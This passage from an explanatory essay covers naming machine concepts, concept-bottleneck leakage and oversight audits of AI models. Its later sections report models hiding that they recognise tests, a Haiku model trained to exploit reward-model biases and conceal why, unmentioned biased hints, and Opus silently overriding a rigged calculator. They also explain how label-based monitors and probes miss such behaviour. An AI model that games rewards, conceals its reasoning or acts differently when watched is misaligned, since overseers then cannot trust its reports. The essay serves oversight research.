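More capable models may not need a trained vector either. Hewitt and colleagues tried defining an invented word with ten examples in the prompt. On five of the simple concepts, this closed 46% of the gap for Gemma 3 4B, 86% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 96% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two Gemini models could pick up a word from examples without training, much as people do.

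In the first paper, Hewitt and colleagues made the clearest attempt to carry a concept from a machine to people. They had Gemma score several of its own answers to each question, then trained a word on the difference between the highest and lowest scores. The word was meant to capture Gemma's concept of a good answer. Gemma's scores averaged 3.8 out of 5 when they asked for an answer that was extremely good in this sense, and 3.2 when they asked for one that was extremely *not* good.

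They then read some of the answers. Gemma wrote an effusive recipe when asked for a "good" tiramisu recipe, but refused when asked for a "not good" one, on the grounds that it might be unsafe. Gemma did often give refusals its lowest scores, so the researchers had learned something true about it. But they could immediately describe this in English, and they could have found it by reading the scored answers, without training a word.

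### People and models agreeing on names

Other experiments have tested whether people and models can settle on names together, though none involved concepts that only a machine had. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) taught 15 people and the model Llama 3 70B an invented vocabulary for groups of coloured shapes, with words such as "watopo". Each person and the model then took turns naming a picture and picking the named picture out of four. These pairs succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 80% for pairs of people by the last round and 25% for guessing. The words changed during the game, and the final vocabularies were more like those of human pairs than those of model pairs. People and a model can therefore share invented words, at least for shapes, colours and numbers.

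In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had two partners take turns describing ten tangrams (figures made from simple geometric shapes) over 50 rounds. The partners could use any words they liked, and the researchers looked for shorthand that both came to understand.

| Partners | Correct at the start | Correct by the end | Words per description, start to end |
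|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 to 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 to 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | 70% | about 30 by the end |

People mostly compared the figures to familiar things, such as an ice skater, while pairs of GPT-5 mostly described the figures' geometry. In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to use short comparisons as people do. Its messages became as short as human pairs' messages, and accuracy improved a little, but the mixed pairs still did worse than human pairs. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need to see the figures in similar ways before they can build a shared shorthand. If so, the concepts that Hewitt and colleagues most want to name, which people and models see differently, will be the hardest for a person and a model to name together.

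Training can help models develop shorthand that people understand. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) trained a model through games between models, rewarding descriptions that were both successful and short. When the model later described photographs to people, its messages became 41% shorter over a game while success rose by 16%. Only the model gave descriptions, so people had to learn its shorthand. But the photographs showed ordinary scenes, and people could see everything the model was describing.

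Models can also coin words without human help. In *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models*, Sendra-Arranz, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2026) had groups of up to 20 AI agents invent names for computer-generated pictures of strange creatures, rocks and objects. Every group reached near-complete agreement. This took an average of 16 rounds for two agents naming three pictures, and 4,572 rounds for 20 agents naming ten. However, the agents agreed only with one another. The system also linked each new word to nearby English ones, such as "rock" or "creature". These links could help someone guess roughly what a new word refers to, but they mostly show what it has in common with existing words.

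### What a real test would look like

To show that a new word can teach people a machine concept, an experiment would have to separate the effect of the word from that of the examples. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas learned from examples alone, so a group that also learned a name would have to do better than that. One possible design is:

1. Find a feature that reappears when researchers retrain the SAE, and check that people can't reliably recognise it from the best available English description.
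2. Teach the model a word for it, using both questions and requests, so that the model can recognise the concept and name it.
3. Divide people at random into four groups. The first studies examples with the new word, the second studies the same examples without it, and the third gets the English description. The fourth gets the new word with examples chosen at random, to show how much people improve through practice.
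4. Test everyone on new examples, both immediately and a few weeks later. Then ask the people who learned the word to use it in requests to the model, and to teach it to somebody else.

The new examples should include cases where people and the model are likely to disagree. Children usually apply a new word to things of the same shape rather than the same colour, and a model might apply it differently. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) compares how people and models that process both pictures and text apply newly taught words to new examples, so its approach could help researchers choose these cases.

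The model could also do some of the teaching. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that models keep track of what a person knows and correct misunderstandings over a conversation. A fifth group could learn this way, provided that researchers checked the model's explanations against the feature's activity. Otherwise people might learn a made-up explanation, like the invented Greek etymology.

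Such an experiment would need to be much larger than the one with four grandmasters. Having a word raised accuracy by about five percentage points in the English and Chinese experiment. If the name had a similar effect here, raising accuracy from 82% to 87%, each group would have to make about 800 judgements for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more in practice because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If the people who learned the word did no better than those who saw only the examples, the examples would have taught the concept, and the word would be just a convenient way to refer to it.

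## What does this mean for oversight that relies on verbal labels?

Nobody has yet shown that a new word can teach people a concept that only a machine had, so the people who oversee AI systems still rely on the words they already have. Words enter their work in at least four places, and a poor label causes different trouble in each:

| Where words come in | No word fits | The label is too loose | Different things share the label |
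|---|---|---|---|
| Searching a list of features by label | The search misses the feature | The search returns a feature that is also active on other things | The overseer gets many results and may check the wrong one |
| A model that has to decide through named concepts | The model loses accuracy or carries the information some other way | Extra information travels inside the concept | Correcting one property also changes another |
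| An audit that reads descriptions of internal states | The description leaves the state out or uses the nearest familiar phrase | The reader assumes more than the activation supports | The audit counts different states as one |
| Reading a model's written reasoning | The model acts on something it never mentions | The reader and the model understand a word differently | Different reasons look the same on the page |

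### Extra information inside a named concept

A concept bottleneck model first scores the input on a list of named concepts, then makes its decision from those scores. A model that identifies birds might score a photograph for "black wings" and "medium-sized" before it names a species. An expert can read the scores, correct any that are wrong, and see whether the answer changes. This design seems well suited to oversight because the model appears able to use only concepts that people have named.

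In practice, a score can carry more information than its name suggests. Suppose a model has to tell crows from ravens, which are equally common, and "black wings" is the only concept on its list:

| Bird | Correct value of "black wings" | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Crow | 1 | 0.98 |
| Raven | 1 | 0.92 |

The correct values are the same, so nobody could use them to do better than 50%. But the second part of the model can learn that 0.98 means a crow and 0.92 means a raven, and so get every bird right. Researchers call this leakage. If C is the correct value of the concept, Ĉ is the model's score and Y is the right answer, leakage occurs when

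I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y)

where I is the amount of information one thing gives about another, as in the colour-naming model. Here the score gives 1 bit of information about the species and the correct value gives none.

Correcting a leaky score can make the model's prediction worse. An expert who sees a score of 0.92 for a raven's black wings might raise it to 1, and the model would then classify the bird as a crow. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) gives a similar warning. It measures leakage as how far a model's accuracy exceeds the maximum possible with correct concept values. The excess is 50 percentage points in this example.

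Most researchers who work on these models therefore want to eliminate leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some of it is necessary because lists of named concepts are usually incomplete. If "scales" is not on the list, a model that uses only the list will struggle to recognise reptiles. He compared two bird-identifying models that had the same 22 named concepts. One could use nothing else, while the other also had 500 unnamed numbers:

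| | Named concepts only | With 500 unnamed numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Species identified correctly | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Accuracy of the concept scores (AUC) | 0.939 | 0.937 |

An overseer who checked only the concept scores could not have told these models apart. In this case the extra information was outside the named concepts. The second model still responded well when someone corrected its concepts, because its training had penalised wrong answers even when all the named concepts were correct.

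Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that an accurate model with a partial explanation is better than an inaccurate one. That is reasonable for identifying birds, but less reassuring for a model that decides who gets a loan, where the unnamed information might include an applicant's race. He replies that no model can fully explain its predictions if its list of concepts is incomplete. But if a model really uses only the named concepts, those concepts explain its decisions, including the wrong ones.

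In many recent designs, the names hardly matter at all. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that such models could sort pictures into 100 categories with over 85% accuracy when the "concepts" were random strings or terms from Roman law. This happens when both steps only multiply numbers and add them up. Suppose the right decision depends on x − y, where x and y describe the picture. The model could score the concept "fifth" as x + y and the concept "handle" as x + 2y. The second step can then recover exactly what it needs:

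3(x + y) − 2(x + 2y) = x − y

Tapli and colleagues fixed this by adding a step that sets negative numbers to zero between the picture and the concepts. With that step, the choice of concepts did affect accuracy.

Even a low leakage score doesn't prove that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and the one with almost no leakage predicted its answers from the picture instead of the concepts.

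### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers read it for signs of trouble. But the reasoning may leave out what influenced the answer. Šekrst and Geld cite experiments in which models followed a biased hint without mentioning it.

Overseers look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When testers asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations and the older Opus 4.5 identified 12.5%. But Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned an evaluation only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Someone who read only the models'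 written reasoning would have concluded that awareness had fallen from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

Asking the model afterwards is also a problem, because the question may lead it to notice something it had missed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used NLAs in Anthropic's pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. NLAs turn activations into English, but they often get details wrong. In one test, Opus learned that an engineer called Kyle was going to replace it and that he was having an affair. Opus did not blackmail him and never mentioned a test in its reasoning, but the NLA's text included the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

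To measure this more systematically, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from Opus's responses in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. Another model judged whether each description showed evaluation awareness. The researchers counted a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if at least one of its descriptions did. The judge agreed with the human grades on 97% of the 186 descriptions that two of the researchers graded by hand.

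By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, Opus mentioned a test in none of the transcripts. Noqta (2026) reports rates of about 26% for a set of coding problems and 16% for a test of destructive coding, but less than 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai. The NLA flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

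These percentages depend heavily on the rule for counting. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

of transcripts in which Opus was never aware of a test. The rule can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the written reasoning did, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accordingly recommend using the rates to compare evaluations, and not to estimate how often Opus believes it is in one.

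### A belief about testing, or a reaction to odd prompts?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not observe what Opus believed, so they changed things that should affect it. The NLA measure was higher on evaluations than in real use. It stayed the same or fell when they made the prompts more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made the compound. It rose when they steered Opus towards a direction associated with testing and fell when they steered it away.

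Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between evaluations and real use. But they point out that a state representing artificial prompts, or the format of a benchmark, would respond to the rewritten prompts in the same way. The researchers made the steering direction by comparing a prompt that announced a test with one that did not, so it is more closely connected to testing than the rewritten prompts are. Even so, adding that direction may just give the NLA something about tests to report, without showing what Opus was representing before.

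Some descriptions that the judge counted as awareness are also ambiguous. One refers to "a complex GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a well-known set of science questions). Recognising that a question resembles those used in tests does not require believing that one is being tested.

The confusion between format and purpose is a real problem for another common method. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations from labelled examples. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained one in the usual way, on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests. She trained a second probe on four kinds of text, so that format no longer gave away the answer. The table shows how often each probe classified a text as an evaluation:

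| Text | Usual probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Ordinary user requests | 0% | 0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Casual dialogue from a benchmark | 0% | 100% |

The usual probe had learned to recognise the format. The second probe did much better, but it was trained and tested on examples from the same four sources, so it may have learned to recognise the sources. Devbunova studied one model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and her results don't show that the NLA has the same problem.

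Overseers also disagree about what the label "evaluation awareness" covers. The grading instructions in *Value Leakage* (2026) count any mention of an artificial scenario. Donnelly and colleagues separately count how often a model mentions that it has been given a test question and how often it mentions that someone may intend to evaluate it. On one set of exam questions, an ordinary language model mentioned being given a test question 34.5% of the time but never mentioned that someone might intend to evaluate it. Two studies could therefore report very different rates of evaluation awareness for the same transcripts.

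A label that covers both "this is a test" and "this isn't real" may combine states with opposite effects on behaviour. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) varied how they presented harmful requests to 35 open models. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response lowered compliance by an average of 4.8 percentage points, while calling the situation hypothetical raised it in a few models, by 30 points in one case. Across a larger set of experiments, only 1 of 15 correlations between different measures of evaluation awareness was significant.

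A better experiment would vary whether a prompt looks artificial separately from whether the conversation is a test. Some prompts would look artificial but come from real users, such as a student who pastes in an exam question. Others would look natural but mention in passing that the conversation is a test. If the NLA's text mentioned testing only for the second group, the belief reading would be much more convincing.

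If Opus behaves differently when a prompt looks artificial, its test results may not predict its behaviour with real users, whether or not it treats the prompt as a test. More realistic prompts should help if the problem is artificiality, but if the model is responding to signs of a test, it might learn to detect them in realistic prompts too.

### Auditing a deliberately misaligned model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried NLAs on a model whose problem they already knew. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study described 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The researchers then trained Haiku to act on 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal why. An AI agent had to discover that Haiku was exploiting biases described in the training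 documents.

Noqta reports that agents with an NLA succeeded 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for the baselines. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) gives the same success rate. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found that the NLA's text linked chocolate to known biases in reward models.

SAEs did not reliably help. They had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. Even if every label had been accurate, the auditor would still have missed that idea, which English can express in a phrase. Free text has an advantage over a list of features here because it can combine words to describe something the list has no entry for.

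The result has limits. The NLA started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had already learned about the invented study, though this would also be true in a real audit. An NLA trained on a later layer did not mention reward models. Agents that could search the documents containing the study did well without an NLA.

### What a clean search is worth

Suppose that 10% of models have some dangerous disposition, and that searching their features by label finds it 70% of the time and never raises a false alarm. For 1,000 models, the results would be:

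| | Search finds it | Search finds nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Safe models | 0 | 900 | 900 |

The search finds nothing in 930 models, of which 30 are dangerous. The risk for a model that passes is therefore 30/930, or about 3.2%. In general, if the risk beforehand is *r* and the search finds the problem with probability *d*, the risk after a clean search is

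*r*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *rd*)

At a detection rate of 15%, the best reported for the agents in the last section, a search that found nothing would lower the estimated risk only from 10% to 8.6%.

A second search would help only if it caught some of the models the first one missed. If the two searches' misses were independent, passing both would reduce the risk to about 1%. But if the first search missed those 30 models because none of their features had a suitable label, searching the same labels again would miss the same 30, and the risk would stay at 3.2%. A method that fails for different reasons would be better.

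False alarms barely change the risk that remains after a clean result, but they make a positive result weaker evidence of danger. If the search also flagged 10% of the safe models, the risk after a clean result would be 3.6%, and only 70 of the 160 flagged models would be dangerous.

The 70% is the hardest number to obtain. Researchers usually estimate it by planting problems in models, and they can plant only problems they can think of and describe. The true rate is probably lower for problems nobody has named.

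### Do overseers already have the words they need?

Overseers mostly want to know whether a model is deceiving people, seeking power or planning to cause harm. People have talked about these things for thousands of years, and language models learned from text that discusses them, so the models probably have similar concepts. If so, missing names for obscure features would matter little for safety.

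The important words exist, and audits already depend on them. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* screens NLA texts with questions such as whether a description indicates that the model is lying or knows it is being tested. But having the word "deception" helps less if the model groups cases differently than people do. A feature might be active on lies and on a villain's lines in a story, but not on true statements chosen to mislead. The label "deception" would look accurate until somebody checked the fictional lines and the misleading true statements.

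One doubtful case comes from the Opus audit, where a rigged calculator gave a wrong answer and Opus silently replaced it with its own. The NLA's text mentioned deception only at the token where Opus gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that Opus had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. A search for "deception" would have found this transcript, but a person would still have had to decide what the word meant there.

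Donnelly and colleagues' experiment offers a more direct test. They trained a model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it believed it was in an evaluation, but to leave this out of its written reasoning. The training documents used the ordinary idea of an evaluation. The table shows how often the sign appeared:

| Prompts | No hint | Instructions state that it is an evaluation | Instructions state that it is not |
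|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (real users) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

When no hint was given, the sign appeared on nearly all the exam questions but on few of the harmful requests, which are safety tests. An overseer who had checked the sign only on exam questions would have thought it worked almost perfectly, and would then have missed most of the safety tests.

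The last two columns suggest that the model's concept of an evaluation is close to ours, because a plain statement could override the format of the prompt. The difference seems to be in which cues the model responds to without being told. The training examples may have caused some of this difference, since they included only evaluations on which the model had already produced the sign. The risk for the overseer is the same whatever the cause. A familiar word is a good starting point if someone tests it on the cases that matter most.

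### Methods that need no name

Researchers can train a probe on examples of dishonest answers without defining dishonesty in words, but someone still has to choose the examples. Devbunova's usual probe shows how easily those examples can teach the wrong thing. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found that directions for the same concept agreed much less when the concept was presented in different ways than when it was presented in the same way. Using several presentations helps, but adding more examples of one does not.

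Donnelly and colleagues used their model to test ten probes, all trained without information about what the section sign meant. The best had a median AUC of 0.66 across four sets of prompts, measured just before the model began reasoning. Another probe scored 0.93 on one set but close to 0.5 or below on the other three. The prompts in that set began with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicted the sign almost perfectly. Methods that produce words did about as well, with median AUCs of 0.63 and 0.72, so naming wasn't the only difficulty.

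Interventions test what an internal state does without relying on its label. In one experiment that Šekrst and Geld describe, Claude Haiku 3.5 gave Austin as the capital of the state that contains Dallas, but answered Sacramento when researchers replaced an internal feature for Texas with one for California. Such experiments take a lot of work for each prompt, and people still have to decide which behaviour to measure and what counts as a change. For example, Nayan and colleagues found that only 1 of 140 changes in presentation had a significant effect when they used keywords to identify refusals, compared with 21 when a language model judged the same responses.

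Overseers can also look at examples that activate a feature and form their own idea of it, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's chess concepts. They need examples from the feature's whole range, including near misses, because the examples that activate it most strongly can mislead, as they did for the image network's "animals" dimension. Since feeling that they understand a pattern is poor evidence that they do, overseers should then test their idea by predicting the feature's activity on new examples.

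A similar test can score a feature without any explanation. A judge sees four texts that activate the feature and one that doesn't, and picks the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, so a much higher score shows that the judge can see what the four have in common. A low score is harder to interpret, because the feature may be a meaningless mixture or may represent something the judge can't perceive. A person has to decide which possibility is worth investigating.

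Finally, SAEs can help people find concepts they hadn't thought of. Peng and colleagues point out that SAEs have done worse than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. In one comparison covering 113 classification tasks, SAE features did no better than the model's ordinary activations. SAEs are more useful when researchers want to find out which concepts predict an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. The researchers train an SAE on the headlines, select the features that best predict clicks, and have a language model label them. They can then check each label directly by marking which headlines fit it and testing whether those headlines get more clicks. This check has a good chance of revealing errors in the SAE or the labelling.

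The same approach has revealed surprising patterns in the human judgements that companies use to train chatbots, including a preference for some toxic responses. Overseers could use it to look for unexpected influences on a model's decisions, but they would still have to choose which outcome to study and decide which influences are acceptable.

But "unknown" here means only that the researchers couldn't have specified the concept beforehand. Peng and colleagues give the example of surprise, which everyone understands but which a researcher might not have expected to affect clicks. The method still relies on words at the labelling step, so that step would probably exclude a feature that predicted clicks but that nobody could describe. Researchers could record such features and how well they predict clicks, which would at least show how much a list of named concepts leaves out.
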